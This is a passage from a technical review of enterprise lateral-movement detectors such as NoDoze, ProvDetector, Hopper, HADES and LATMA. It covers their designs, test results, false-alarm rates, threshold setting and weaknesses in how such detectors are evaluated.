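Hassan and colleagues illustrate this with two alerts that look almost identical. In both, a program makes an unusual connection to another machine inside the company. One program is ransomware that an employee downloaded by mistake. The other is a diagnostic script that a support technician ran because the employee's computer was slow. The script's path consists of commands that technicians run regularly. The ransomware's path includes a printing service that starts another program and encrypts files,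 which had never happened in the company before.

They tested NoDoze on 191 machines at NEC Labs America over five days, with 50 simulated attacks. The commercial product raised 364 alerts, of which 50 were true and 314 false. With the threshold low enough to keep every true alert, NoDoze also kept 16% of the false ones, or about 50, leaving an analyst about 100 alerts to read. NoDoze also made the graphs much easier to read, reducing the one for a simulated data theft from 5,364 nodes to 23.

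Hassan and colleagues chose that threshold using the labels of the same alerts, so it might not separate new attacks from false alerts as cleanly. NoDoze also can't recover an attack that the commercial product missed. Its false positive rate isn't directly comparable to Siadati and Memon's much lower 0.3%, because it is a share of the false alerts another detector had already raised, while theirs is a share of all logins.

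### Comparing rare paths with normal ones

*You Are What You Do* (Wang, Hassan and colleagues, 2020) uses rarity only to choose which paths to examine. Its system, ProvDetector, looks for malware that hides inside trusted programs. In one example, a malicious Excel file starts a Windows certificate tool, which unpacks a hidden program. That program uses another Windows tool to connect to the attacker. Wang and colleagues argue that each step looks normal on its own and only the whole sequence is strange. A product of edge probabilities could easily miss such a path because it doesn't account for which steps normally follow each other.

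ProvDetector examines one run of a program at a time:

1. It builds a provenance graph for the run.
2. It scores each event by the share of the organisation's machines on which the event occurs, adjusted for how often the items at either end gain new connections.
3. It extracts the 20 paths with the lowest product. Converting the scores to surprises turns this into a search for the longest paths in a graph without loops, which a standard algorithm can do quickly.
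4. It writes each path as a sentence, such as "Word writes a text file, which Outlook reads". A language-processing method then turns the sentence into an embedding, a list of 100 numbers that is similar for similar paths.
5. It compares each embedding with those from benign runs of the same program. A path is an outlier if it is much more isolated than its neighbours.
6. It flags the run if enough of the 20 paths are outliers.

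The raw product favours long paths in step 3. This does less harm there than it would in a final score, because a long but ordinary path should still resemble other benign paths in step 5.

Wang and colleagues recorded activity on 306 Windows machines in a company for three months to build the benign baseline. They then tested ProvDetector on 1,150 benign runs of 23 programs and 1,150 runs that real malware had taken over. With the threshold set at four outlying paths, ProvDetector caught every malicious run, and 99.5% of the runs it flagged were malicious. That implies about six false alarms, or 0.5% of the benign runs. Each of the company's machines started about 23 runs of these programs a day, so the same rate would produce around 35 false alarms a day across all 306 machines.

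Those results are for malware on single machines. ProvDetector's method of selecting and comparing paths could also work for paths between machines, but Wang and colleagues did not test it on lateral movement.

### Predicting edges with learned embeddings

Embeddings can also represent accounts and machines. Like Siadati and Memon's patterns, they capture which accounts and machines usually connect, but the detector learns them from the graph and needs no list of departments or applications. The detector scores a new login by how poorly the model predicts it.

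*Detecting Lateral Movement in Enterprise Computer Networks with Unsupervised Graph AI* (Bowman, Laprade and colleagues, 2020) describes an early detector of this kind, built from login records. The detector takes 20 random walks of 10 steps each from every node in the login graph. It then adjusts the nodes' embeddings until it can predict a node from those near it on the walks, so nodes with similar connections get similar embeddings. It trains a simple model on real edges and an equal number of made-up ones to estimate the probability of an edge between any two nodes, and raises an alert for any login with a probability below 0.1.

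In one illustration, Alice works in human resources but has never logged in to the department's email server. A rule that flags every new login would raise an alert when she first logs in. The embedding model should give the login a high probability, because Alice's other connections resemble those of colleagues who use the server.

Bowman and colleagues tested this on logs from Los Alamos National Laboratory that included a team's simulated intrusion. They trained the detector on 40 days of logs and tested it on 18. It caught 85% of the 749 malicious login events and wrongly flagged 0.9% of benign ones. A rule that flagged every first-time login caught 72% and wrongly flagged 4.4%. The embeddings did better on both measures, but 0.9% still came to 107,960 false alerts, or about 6,000 a day.

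Bowman and colleagues then added three filters, which discarded logins seen before, logins that involved no user account, and anomalies that shared no machine or account with another anomaly. The filters removed nearly 40% of the false alerts and less than 1% of the true ones. More than 3,500 false alerts a day remained, and even that figure may be optimistic because they designed the filters after studying the results on the same data.

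Newer detectors borrow more directly from large language models. *CyberGFM* (2026) treats random walks through the graph as sentences, hides parts of them and trains a model to fill in the gaps. Larroche's detector UltraLMD++ (2025) uses a small graph foundation model without training it further. Others had already trained that model to predict missing edges in general collections of facts, which included no security data.

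UltraLMD++ divides the logs into short time windows and scores the edges in each one:

1. It gives the model two graphs of past activity. One contains everything so far, and the other contains only the past windows most similar to the current one. A login that is normal on a Monday afternoon can therefore still look strange on a Saturday night.
2. For each edge, the model estimates how likely the destination is given the source, and how likely the source is given the destination. The edge's score is the surprise of the less likely of the two, averaged over both graphs. An edge that already appears in one of the graphs gets 0 for that graph.
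3. If an edge scores higher than all its neighbours, UltraLMD++ lowers its score to that of the highest neighbour. An isolated oddity drops down the ranking, while a cluster of strange edges stays near the top.

Larroche tested it on OpTC, a set of logs from a simulated company network, and on the Los Alamos data. Its AUC-ROC on OpTC was 0.99 out of 1, but there are so many benign edges that even that score hardly helps an analyst. An analyst who checked the ten highest-scoring edges in every six-minute window would read up to 2,400 edges a day and find 6% of the malicious ones. On the Los Alamos data, checking ten edges an hour would find 18% of the distinct malicious edges. Under the same conditions, Argus, a leading detector trained on each network's own logs, found 3% on OpTC and 11% on the Los Alamos data.

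Larroche argues that low recall can be enough, because an intruder usually makes many moves and an analyst may only need to find one. This argument is reasonable for OpTC, which has 626 malicious edges, but less so for the payroll break-in, which has two. UltraLMD++ may have a more practical advantage in that it needs no retraining. Its scores stayed fairly stable as the Los Alamos network changed, while the highest scores from Argus drifted slightly upward.

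### Rare but harmless

All these detectors assume that malicious activity is rare, but, as Powell puts it, "novelty does not imply malice." Network administrators are the hardest case because they have access to many machines, often log in to one for the first time, and hold the accounts that intruders most want to steal.

In Siadati and Memon's data from a normal company, between 5% and 15% of logins in the fifth month had no exact precedent in the previous four. Of about 160,000 distinct logins, at least 8,000 were new each day. Employees travelled or worked from home, moved to new tasks, and connected to new servers. Learned patterns explained most of these changes. The remaining false alerts came mainly from administrators, whose legitimate logins were often too infrequent to enter the baseline, and from new accounts and machines whose attributes were missing from the company's records.

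ProvDetector provides the most direct evidence that a better rarity score wouldn't solve the problem. Wang and colleagues tested the path's rarity score alone, without comparing embeddings. At the best threshold they report, it found only 36% of malicious paths, and 84% of the paths it flagged were malicious. The full system found 99%, and 96% of the paths it flagged were malicious. The rarity score did badly because benign runs also contain very rare paths. Opening an unusual document or visiting an obscure website can create one.

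Rare but legitimate behaviour remains an open problem. *On fair and realistic performance evaluations for graph-based lateral movement detectors* (2026) names it as the reason anomaly detectors raise so many false alarms. The most successful designs combine rarity with another reason for suspicion, such as a program started remotely, an existing alert or a nearby anomaly. Hopper, the detector developed on Dropbox's logins, uses a credential switch.

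The assumption can also fail because malicious activity is sometimes common. Siadati and Memon acknowledge that their detector can't catch an intruder who uses a stolen credential to log in from one machine to another if the credential's owner normally makes the same login. The payroll break-in begins with such a login.

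## Hopper: credential switches plus anomaly scores

Hopper looks for two properties that an intruder's path should have even if every login on it is common. It measures rarity only when the logs don't show clearly whether a path has them. Of the published detectors, Hopper comes closest to what an agent detector would need, because it follows one actor through a change of credentials.

### Two properties of an attack path

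Hopper's specification treats a path as suspicious if it has both of these properties:

1. At least one login uses credentials that don't belong to the causal user, which is Hopper's term for the originating principal.
2. The path reaches at least one machine that the causal user can't access with their own credentials.

The payroll break-in has both properties. Ho and colleagues expect neither in legitimate work, where people should log in as themselves to machines they have permission to use.

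Looking for credential switches can also reveal signs of credential theft without detailed host logs. HOLMES and RapSheet need those logs because they look for the theft on the machine where it happens. Hopper looks for the later login with the stolen credential, and most operating systems record logins by default.

Ho (2020) calls the approach specification-based anomaly detection in *Thwarting Sophisticated Enterprise Attacks*. An organisation may face a serious intrusion only once every few months or years, and some intrusions go unnoticed, so a machine-learning model has almost no labelled attacks to learn from. Hopper doesn't need them because its specification describes what to look for.

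However, login records don't directly show either property. Hopper has to infer who was using each account. It also has no list of permissions, so it treats a machine as off limits if the causal user hasn't logged in to it in the past 30 days. An employee who uses a long-standing permission for the first time therefore looks the same as one who never had it.

### Removing logins that give no access

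The Dropbox data contains 784,459,506 successful logins from January 2019 to April 2020, made under 634 accounts between 2,327 machines. Hopper discards more than 99.5% of them before it builds any paths.

Most of the discarded records are by-products of Windows, such as printing jobs, logins to update and logging servers, and ordinary users' logins to domain controllers, the servers that check identities on a Windows network. When a user asks a domain controller for a Kerberos ticket, the controller records a login even though the user gains no access to it. Removing these records leaves about 19.5 million logins.

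Hopper then looks for automation. It lists every combination of source, destination and account that meets three conditions:

- it occurs at least as often as a job that runs once an hour;
- it appears on at least half of the days in the historical data;
- the account name doesn't match any employee's.

Dropbox's security team approved about 30 of these automated routes, which accounted for more than 16 million logins. Many came from servers synchronising files with their copies in other regions, or from version-control and bug-tracking software exchanging updates. The accounts had few privileges and could make only a limited set of remote calls, so Ho and colleagues consider them low-risk. But Hopper would not detect an intruder who took over one of these accounts and kept to its usual route.

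That leaves 3,527,844 logins, with a median of 4,098 a day.

### Inferring who made each login

For each remaining login, Hopper looks for earlier logins that could have led to it. An earlier login qualifies if it reached the machine where the later one started and happened no more than 24 hours before it. Dropbox limits remote sessions to 24 hours, after which the user has to authenticate again, creating a new record. Hopper repeats the search from each earlier login to produce a set of possible paths.

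The start of a path determines its causal user. If the path begins on an employee's computer, the causal user is that computer's owner. If it begins on a server, Hopper has to rely on the account name in the first login. Hopper also stops searching when it reaches a bastion, a hardened gateway that guards part of the network. Dropbox's bastions require strong authentication, such as a password and a hardware token, so Hopper assumes the account name is genuine.

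Hopper then gives each path one of three labels. The hop from the file server to the payroll machine, under the administrator's account, could produce any of them:

- **Clear:** The administrator hasn't logged in to the file server in the past 24 hours, but the accountant has. Whoever opened the payroll session must have switched credentials.
- **Unclear:** Both of them have logged in to the file server in the past 24 hours. The path that starts with the accountant would involve a switch, but she may have had nothing to do with the payroll login.
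- **Benign:** This is the other possible path in the same situation, in which the administrator logged in to the file server and then to payroll under the same account.

A login from an employee's own computer under another account is always a clear switch, because Hopper knows who owns the computer.

Even a clear label shows only that somebody switched credentials, not who did. If one of the accountant's colleagues had also used the file server that morning, Hopper would infer a second clear path with the colleague as its causal user.

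Searching backward like this risks the dependency explosion that affects provenance graphs. Hopper limits this risk by keeping a watchlist of paths that may include a switch. For each new login, it checks only one step back to see whether the login involves a switch or extends a path on the watchlist. It drops a path from the list once its last login is more than 24 hours old, and counts a repeated path only once per day.

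Dropbox's network also helped, because the average shortest route between machines was 2.12 hops and more than 90% of machines exchanged logins with no more than ten others in either direction. Hopper inferred 3,357,353 two-hop paths with a possible switch and 829,044 three-hop paths, but only 138 longer ones. Building the paths for all 15 months took 35 minutes of processor time.

### The rule for clear paths

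Hopper discards every path on which the causal user kept to their own credentials. It also exempts four kinds of path that would otherwise look suspicious, about 170,000 in all:

- one-hop paths involving a user or computer that is less than a week old;
- logins from a computer that an administrator is setting up for a new owner;
- one-hop paths in which an employee uses an approved service account;
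- one-hop paths from a bastion and two-hop paths through one.

Service accounts are an exception to the idea that people should log in as themselves. For example, a Dropbox engineer who builds a new version of the desktop application runs a script that starts test jobs on other machines under a shared testing account. This credential switch is real but routine. Hopper finds such accounts by looking for names that belong to no employee and appear in logins from more than ten machines. The security team then approves each account. Exempting these accounts removed about 42,000 paths.

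Hopper raises an alert if a clear path passes these checks and includes any machine that the causal user hasn't accessed in the past 30 days.

This rule would catch the original payroll break-in as long as the administrator hadn't used the file server within the previous day, even if the administrator logged in to payroll from the file server every week. A detector that scored only the rarity of that login would give it a lower score with each repetition.

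### Scoring unclear paths

An unclear path must also reach a machine that is new to its causal user, or Hopper discards it. Hopper then measures three things over the past 30 days:

- **Before the switch:** the number of days on which the rarest login before the switch occurred.
- **After the switch:** the same number for the rarest login from the switch onward.
- **End to end:** the number of days on which any path connected the first machine to the last.

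Suppose the administrator logs in to the file server at 08:30 for maintenance. The intruder arrives from the accountant's laptop at 09:02 and uses the administrator's password to open payroll at 09:07. The path is now unclear, because the payroll login could have followed either earlier login. In the past 30 days, the accountant logged in to the file server on 20 days, the administrator logged in from there to payroll on 2 days, and no path connected the laptop to payroll. The path from the laptop to payroll therefore has the values 20, 2 and 0.

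Hopper compares these values with those of past paths. A real history would contain more than 100,000 logins, but three are enough to show the calculation:

| Past path | Weight | Before the switch | After the switch | End to end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Login A, only possible path | 1 | 25 | 18 | 16 |
| Login B, one possible path | 0.5 | 22 | 9 | 8 |
| Login B, other possible path | 0.5 | 12 | 9 | 3 |
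| Login C, only possible path | 1 | 8 | 1 | 1 |

The weight, or path certainty, is 1 divided by the number of possible paths for that login. Without this weight, a login from a server with 40 recent visitors would count 40 times, although only one of its paths is real.

Each value gets a sub-score, which is the weighted share of past paths with a higher value:

- Before the switch: login A and one path for login B exceed 20 days, so the sub-score is (1 + 0.5) / 3 = 0.5.
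- After the switch: login A and both paths for login B exceed 2 days, so the sub-score is (1 + 0.5 + 0.5) / 3 ≈ 0.67.
- End to end: every past path exceeds 0 days, so the sub-score is 3 / 3 = 1.

The score is their product, 0.5 × 0.67 × 1 ≈ 0.33.

Whether a score of 0.33 triggers an alert depends on the alert budget. With a budget of 5 alerts a day, Hopper takes the 150 most suspicious unclear paths from the past 30 days and raises an alert if the new path scores at least as high as the lowest of them. The intruder's path would trigger an alert if that lowest score were 0.30, but not if it were 0.40. The budget is an average, so the number of alerts varies from day to day. If a path contains several possible switches, Hopper scores each one and uses the highest score.

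Hopper uses the rarest login on each side of the switch, so adding ordinary hops doesn't help an intruder as it would if Hopper used an average. But because Hopper multiplies its sub-scores, a very common first hop could hide an unusual second one. If the accountant had used the file server on 26 of the 30 days, no past path in the table would have a higher value before the switch. That sub-score would be 0, and so would the whole score, however strange the login to payroll was. In a real history the sub-score would rarely be exactly 0, but it could still be low enough to hide the second hop.

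### The test at Dropbox

Dropbox had no record of a real lateral movement attack, so Ho and colleagues tested Hopper on one attack by the company's red team (security staff who play the intruder) and 326 simulated ones. They trained Hopper on the first two months of data and tested it on the remaining 13.

The red team started from a volunteer's laptop, explored the network, stole a system administrator's credentials from a server and used them to reach a domain controller. The administrator had recently logged in to that server, so the path was unclear. Hopper ranked it as the most suspicious path of the day and the 45th most suspicious of the month. Ho and colleagues had fixed Hopper's design and settings before looking at the red team's data.

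The simulator started attacks from the computers of 50 randomly chosen employees. At each step, the simulated intruder gained the credentials of people who had recently used the machine, and could then log in wherever those credentials worked. Some intruders stopped at the first machine their victim couldn't have reached, some spread like ransomware to as many as 50 machines, and others took the shortest route to a valuable server. The simulator also made some intruders stealthier by restricting which logins they could make.

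| Restriction on the intruder | Attacks | Detected |
|---|---|---|
| None | 122 | 113 |
| Repeats only logins that legitimate users had made | 41 | 37 |
| Uses credentials only where their owner was recently active | 123 | 121 |
| Both restrictions | 41 | 38 |
| **Total, including the red team** | **327** | **309** |

Hopper detected 94.5% of the attacks, where an attack counted as detected if any of its paths raised an alert. The rule for clear paths caught 138 attacks and the scoring caught 171.

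These results show that Hopper reliably finds attacks that fit its specification. They are weaker evidence that real attacks fit that specification, because the simulator is based on much the same assumptions. For example, one type of simulated attack ends only when the intruder reaches a machine that the first victim couldn't access, which is Hopper's second property. The red-team attack is the only one that Ho and colleagues didn't design, although they required the team to move by logging in.

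### Missed attacks and false alarms

Hopper missed 18 attacks, nine of them because of mistakes in the company's records, such as a server listed as an employee's computer or a laptop listed under the wrong owner. None of these nine intruders was trying to be stealthy, and Hopper would have caught all of them as clear credential switches if the records had been right.

The other nine were stealthy attacks that Hopper scored too low. Every login in them had occurred on at least three earlier days. Raising the budget from 5 to 11 alerts a day would have caught all nine, but scoring would then have produced about 2,200 false alarms over the 13 months instead of 1,344.

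At the original budget, Hopper raised 3,560 false alarms in 396 days, or about 9 a day. Ho and colleagues report this as a false positive rate of 0.12%, measured against the 2.94 million logins left after filtering. Nine alerts a day is manageable, but an analyst would have had to read all 3,560 to find one intrusion, which was carried out by the red team.

The rule for clear paths produced 2,216 of the false alarms. About 920, a quarter of all the false alarms, came from administrators setting up laptops at a remote office that the exemption for new computers didn't cover. Better information about the company's network might have removed them. About 220 more came from employees using a special service account.

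Wrong guesses about who made a login caused 19% of the false alarms for clear paths and more than 49% of those for unclear ones. Many involved gateway machines that several administrators share. When one administrator logged in from a gateway to a rarely used server, Hopper sometimes attributed the login to another who had used the gateway that day. Ho and colleagues suggest ignoring switches between administrators, since one administrator's account probably gives another little extra access. That would be risky in a company where administrators look after separate systems.

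Ho and colleagues also ran Siadati and Memon's detector, which looks for structurally anomalous logins, on the same filtered data with the same exemptions. It detected 309 attacks but raised 27,927 false alarms, nearly eight times as many as Hopper. When they set it to raise about as many false alarms as Hopper, it detected only 156 attacks.

One simulated attack shows why the results differ. The intruder followed a login that an employee had made on 4 of the past 60 days, then used an administrator's stored credentials to repeat a login that the administrator had made on 3 of those 60 days. Hopper caught this as a clear credential switch because the administrator hadn't visited the first server in the past 24 hours. Siadati and Memon's detector would have had to raise more than 14,000 alerts over the test to catch it.

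The comparison probably overstates Hopper's advantage. A quarter of the attacks consisted entirely of logins that legitimate users had made before, which a detector that looks for rare logins is bound to have difficulty catching. Siadati and Memon's detector also had less information than in its original test, where its data included which application each machine ran. Even so, a factor of eight is large, and the example above shows an advantage in tracking who is using a credential.

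### Assumptions behind the results

Hopper removes the 30 automated routes and exempts the approved service accounts because it assumes that intruders move by hand. This is reasonable when those accounts do a few predictable things and a person would stand out. It would be much harder to defend for AI agents, which are automated themselves, and neither exemption is safe if an intruder can work through the same accounts.

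Some filtering is unavoidable. *On fair and realistic performance evaluations for graph-based lateral movement detectors* argues that a filter is realistic only if defenders could apply it without already knowing which events are malicious. Hopper's filters seem to meet that standard, since they depend on login types and routines the security team recognises. However, another organisation would have to draw up its own lists and might find many more than 30 routes.

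Hopper depends even more on tight permissions. Dropbox deliberately tries to give employees access only to what they need. If most employees could open the payroll database, an intruder on the accountant's laptop could go straight there under her name, and Hopper would discard the path as benign. Ho and colleagues acknowledge this and recommend that organisations with loose permissions fix them first.

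Hopper also depends on paths staying short. In a network where people often move from one shared server to another, unclear paths could produce far more false alarms. Ho and colleagues expect other companies' networks to be as flat as Dropbox's, because most employees connect directly to the service they want. However, they tested Hopper only on Dropbox's network.

The data leaves out failed logins, so an intruder who tries a stolen password on ten machines and gets into one appears to have made a single login. Ho and colleagues suggest that later work could use the failures as more evidence.

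A patient intruder could use the 24-hour limit to evade Hopper. Malware on a shared server could wait until the intruder's own login is more than a day old, then move to another machine just after the administrator next logs in. Hopper would connect the new login to the administrator's visit and label the path benign. When Ho and colleagues doubled the limit to 48 hours, detection fell to 89.9%, with false alarms still at about 9 a day. A longer limit would not prevent this evasion, because Hopper would still be able to attribute the new login to the administrator's visit.

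### Replication and later detectors

Outsiders can't repeat the Dropbox test because the login data is confidential, though Ho and colleagues published their attack simulator. In *Replication*, Bouček and Husák tested other lateral movement detectors, but only ones that use network traffic and have public code.

Bouček and Husák's results are a reason for caution about any detector that only its designers have tested. Euler's results on the Los Alamos data held up well, but Jbeil, which reportedly caught 99% of malicious events on that data, caught only about 54% when they ran it. They attribute some of the discrepancies for other detectors to differences in how researchers filter and label the data.

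*HADES* (Liu, Bao and colleagues, 2024) addresses Hopper's main source of uncertainty. Windows gives each login session an identifier and attaches it to the activity in that session. If the accountant and the administrator are both logged in to the file server, the system logs can therefore show whose session opened the connection to payroll. The HADES detector uses these identifiers to link sessions across machines, whereas Hopper has to consider every login from the past day.

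In one simulated attack, connecting machines whenever someone logged in would have given an email server 479 links to other machines. Tracing sessions left only the 4 that belonged to the attack. However, the identifiers need correcting when someone reconnects to a remote desktop session that was left open, because Windows records the new activity under the old identifier. The activity of an intruder with a stolen password would then be mixed with that of the account's owner, so HADES splits the session at the point of reconnection.

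HADES first flags irregular logins, such as one that uses a ticket nobody appears to have requested, and then traces the sessions behind them. In tests with three simulated attacks, the first step raised 282 false alarms. Tracing reduced them to 4 and still detected all three attacks. But each test involved only one attack and three or four target machines, and Liu and colleagues set the threshold at the attack's own score.

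The HADES paper also argues that Hopper's two properties are not reliable enough, since the first step of HADES raised so many false alarms. This is weak evidence against Hopper, because that step looks for irregularities in the login process, not for credential switches or new access, and the paper doesn't test Hopper on its data. HADES also needs detailed system logs from every machine and works only on Windows networks that manage accounts centrally, whereas Hopper needs only login records.

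LATMA, a free tool from the security company Silverfort, is a more direct successor to Hopper. Silverfort's *Analyze AD Traffic with the Lateral Movement Analyzer Tool (Beta)* describes LATMA's algorithm as an enhancement of Hopper. According to the Hack in Paris talk abstract *LATMA*, the motivation was that Hopper had been trained and tested in a single environment and might be tailored to it.

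Silverfort's *Introducing the LATMA Algorithm for Better Lateral Movement Detection* illustrates the problem using an attack on Uber that closely resembles the payroll break-in. The intruders got in with an ordinary user's credentials, found an administrator's credentials in a script and used them to log in to a database.

LATMA spends three weeks learning which logins are normal, then builds a graph of the abnormal ones and searches it for patterns. Kali Linux Tutorials lists five:

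- **White cane:** an account logs in from one machine to several others in a fairly short time, as an intruder might when looking for a target.
- **Bridge:** an account logs in from machine A to B and then from B to C.
- **Switched bridge:** one account logs in from A to B, then a different account logs in from B to C.
- **Weight shift:** a white cane from one machine leads to another white cane from one of the machines it reached.
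- **Blast:** an account logs in to many machines almost at once, as ransomware might.

LATMA's switched bridge pattern is Hopper's credential switch without the requirement to reach a new machine. LATMA groups its patterns into searching, advancing and acting. To compensate for the looser requirement, it raises an alert only when at least two patterns occur in sequence.

Silverfort reports that LATMA detected 95% of lateral movements on dozens of data sets from different organisations, with about one false alarm every three days. That would be a large improvement on Hopper's 9 a day, and testing on many networks addresses Hopper's biggest weakness. But Silverfort doesn't give the number of attacks or the size of the networks. It learned of the attacks from its customers or its own product's alerts, so the 95% leaves out any attacks that both missed.

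LATMA may also keep its false alarm rate low by ignoring too many logins. According to Kali Linux Tutorials, it discards logins to machines used by at least 50 accounts and logins from machines used by at least 20. It also discards any login from a machine that the account has used on at least three days in three weeks. The accountant uses her own laptop every working day, so LATMA would discard the first hop of the payroll break-in, leaving no switched bridge to find.

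## Thresholds, base rates and how detectors are tested

A path triggers an alert only when its score crosses a threshold. The threshold determines how many alerts analysts have to read and which attacks they never see. It also affects published results, because researchers who choose it after looking at the attacks can make a mediocre detector look good.

### Setting the threshold

The simplest threshold is a fixed cut-off, such as the score of 1,378 that Milajerdi and colleagues chose for HOLMES before its live test. To set a quantile threshold, the defender scores a validation period with no known attacks and uses, for example, the score that only one path in a thousand exceeded. With an alert budget, the defender flags as many of the highest-ranked paths as analysts can read, regardless of how high their scores are.

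Suppose a company has 50,000 benign paths a day, and each kind of threshold produces 50 false alerts. The company then merges with another of the same size, or its scores drift upward because people's habits have changed since training.

| Threshold | Activity doubles | Scores drift upward |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed cut-off | 100 false alerts a day | Alerts keep rising until someone changes the cut-off |
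| Quantile of benign scores | 100 false alerts a day | Alerts rise until someone recalculates the quantile |
| Budget of 50 a day | Still 50, but an attack has to outrank twice as many benign paths | Still 50, and the ranking changes only if some scores drift more than others |

Scores can also drift downward, which is more dangerous because nobody notices a missing alert. When Larroche ran UltraLMD++ on the Los Alamos logs, its highest scores fell over the first 400 hours as the detector built up a history for comparing new logins. A fixed cut-off chosen in the first week would have been too high by the third week.

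An alert budget has weaknesses. A budget of ten alerts an hour is about four times as strict in the busiest hour of the Los Alamos data, which has 286,350 edges, as in the quietest, which has 72,717. Ranking a whole day also means waiting until it is over. In *Where the Numbers Come From*, Moon, Kim and Pyeon (2026) replayed detectors' scores in two-hour blocks with a cap on the number of alerts. On one dataset, a cap of ten discarded both alerts from the attack because earlier blocks had filled the queue. On another, a cap of ten kept both attacks, but a cap of five lost both.

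Many detectors that use provenance graphs set the threshold at the highest score in the validation period. This sounds strict, but it leaves the false positive rate to chance. If the validation period contains V benign items, a new benign item from the same distribution is equally likely to take any of the V + 1 places in the combined ranking. It comes top, and raises a false alarm, with probability 1/(V + 1). Among T benign test items, the expected number of false alarms is therefore

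T / (V + 1).

With 10,000 validation items and 100,000 test items, the formula gives about 10 false alarms. Halving the validation data would raise that to about 20. When Moon and colleagues shrank one detector's validation data, without retraining the detector or changing its test scores, the median number of false alarms rose from 2 to 464. The formula also assumes that future data will resemble the validation data. For a detector tested on another dataset, most false alarms came from network connections that had never appeared in training.

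### The base-rate problem

A false positive rate means little without knowing how rare attacks are. Axelsson (2000), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, derived the relationship from Bayes' rule. Suppose a detector examines N events, and a share p of them are attacks. If it detects a share D of the attacks, it raises pDN true alerts. If it wrongly flags a share F of the benign events, it raises (1 − p)FN false ones. The share of alerts that are real is therefore

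pD / (pD + (1 − p)F).

Because p is tiny, 1 − p is almost 1, so half of the alerts point to actual attacks when F is about equal to pD. A useful detector therefore needs a false positive rate about as small as the share of events that are attacks.

Axelsson's example is a small site that produces a million audit records a day and suffers two intrusions a day, each affecting ten records. The proportion of records that involve an intrusion, p, is therefore 0.00002. With perfect detection and a false positive rate of 1 in 100,000, 66% of alerts are real. Lowering the detection rate to 70% only reduces that share to 58%, but raising the false positive rate to 1 in 1,000 reduces it to about 2%, even with perfect detection.

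Axelsson wanted at least half of the alerts to be real. Nobody had measured how many false alarms security staff would tolerate, so Axelsson relied on studies of operators in places such as power stations and paper mills. Those studies suggested that most people would already have stopped trusting an alarm that was wrong half the time.

Real login volumes make the problem much worse. The Los Alamos test data in *On fair and realistic performance evaluations for graph-based lateral movement detectors* contains 369,569,626 logins, of which 702 are malicious, so p is about 1.9 in a million. Bouček and Husák measured a detection rate of 89.6% and a false positive rate of 0.57% for the detector Euler on a filtered version of the same logs. If those rates held for all the logins, Euler would raise:

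- 702 × 0.896 ≈ 629 true alerts;
- 369,568,924 × 0.0057 ≈ 2.1 million false alerts, or about 37,000 a day.

About one alert in 3,350 would be real. For half the alerts to be real, the false positive rate would have to fall to about 1.7 in a million.

The calculation is too pessimistic in one respect, since an analyst may need to find only one of an intruder's logins. If a detector catches 10% of malicious logins and its misses are independent, it has a 96% chance of catching at least one in an intrusion with 30 malicious logins, but only a 19% chance in the payroll break-in, which has two.

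### What the false positive rate counts

Consider a company with 1,000 employees who each log in 20 times a day. Paths can easily outnumber logins, since 100 logins into a file server and 50 out of it could form 5,000 two-hop paths. Suppose the company has 200,000 such paths on the day of the payroll break-in, and a detector catches the whole attack with a false positive rate of 0.1%.

| Unit counted | Benign units | False alerts | True alerts | Share of alerts that are real |
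|---|---|---|---|---|
| Login | 20,000 | 20 | 2 | 9% |
| Two-hop path | 200,000 | 200 | 1 | 0.5% |
| User | 1,000 | 1 | 1 | 50% |

A detector can't get the last row's result just by reporting users instead of logins. If each login has an independent 0.1% chance of a false alarm, a user with 20 logins has a 2% chance of at least one. That would put about 20 innocent employees on the list each day.

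### From the laboratory to a live network

In *Outside the Closed World* (2010), Robin Sommer and Vern Paxson asked why machine learning worked well for spam filtering and product recommendations but was rarely used to find anomalies on live networks. They gave five reasons, all of which concern the task rather than any particular algorithm.

Machine learning is better at recognising what resembles its training data than at finding something new. A spam filter learns from many examples of both spam and ordinary mail, but an anomaly detector typically has only normal activity to learn from, which works only if the training data covers everything normal. Detectors such as Euler and UltraLMD++ partly solve this by predicting which new connections are likely, but unusual legitimate work still causes false alarms.

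Detection errors are also unusually harmful. A bad product recommendation costs a shop almost nothing, but each false alarm takes an analyst's time and one missed intrusion can be ruinous. An alert budget limits the time spent on false alarms, but it also means missing more attacks.

Sommer and Paxson called their third reason the semantic gap: an analyst can see from an anomaly score that something is unusual, but not what it means or whether it matters. The attack stages in HOLMES, the small graphs in NoDoze and the credential switches in Hopper all help with this. Many learned detectors still give the analyst little information, as Guerra, Chapuis and colleagues (2026) found when they retested several in *How Benchmarks and Evaluation Protocols Shape Conclusions in Provenance-Based Intrusion Detection*. On one dataset, about 88% of the processes flagged by Velox, a deliberately simple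 neural network, were malicious, but it found fewer than 1% of the attack's processes. An analyst would know an attack had happened but would have to reconstruct nearly all of it by hand.

Networks also vary greatly, from each other and over time. When Bouček and Husák tried Euler on traffic from another large organisation, it detected nothing at its default setting. After they adjusted the setting, Euler caught 56% of malicious connections but wrongly flagged 34% of benign ones, compared with 0.57% on the Los Alamos data.

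The last reason is that researchers have little good data for testing. Companies rarely release their logs because they contain sensitive information, and simulated networks are less messy than real ones. A commentary in Communications of the ACM connects Sommer and Paxson's criticisms with a later review of ten years of papers from leading security conferences. The review still found major pitfalls in how researchers design and evaluate such systems.

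### The public datasets

Most research on lateral movement relies on two datasets. Los Alamos National Laboratory released the older one in 2015, two years before the Windows events that Turcotte and colleagues describe. It covers 58 days on a real network of about 16,000 machines, so its benign activity is unusually valuable. Its attacks are less varied, since all the malicious logins belong to one simulated intrusion and almost all start from the same machine. The laboratory warns that it labelled only some of the red team's activity, so a few apparent false alarms may be correct detections.

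OpTC, a dataset DARPA released in 2020, comes from a simulated network of 1,000 workstations and a few servers. It covers six days of benign activity and three days of attacks. System logs exist for only half of the workstations and none of the servers, and DARPA described the attacks in a report but did not label individual events.

Research on provenance graphs mostly uses an earlier set of DARPA exercises called E3. Guerra and colleagues found that some of these logs are too uniform to show whether a complex model is better than a simple one. In Cadets, one of the E3 datasets, nearly 225,000 processes share only 130 distinct command lines, and a few simple commands such as "sleep" and "top" dominate.

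Researchers can also generate data. *LMDG* (Mabrouk, Hatem and colleagues, 2025) automates the benign activity, the attacks and the labelling, and traces malicious events back to their origin through the process tree. Generated data could include many more attacks than the public datasets. But scripted users probably behave more regularly than real ones, which would make the attacks easier to find.

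### Scores that depend on the test

Even with good data, a test can make a detector look better than it is. ThreaTrace, a provenance detector, reported a precision of 0.938 on Cadets, which would normally mean that 94% of its alerts were correct. Moon and colleagues reran its code and found that it raised 994 alerts, only seven of them for items labelled as malicious. The scoring method counted malicious items within two hops of an alert as detected, and ignored false alarms within two hops of a malicious item.

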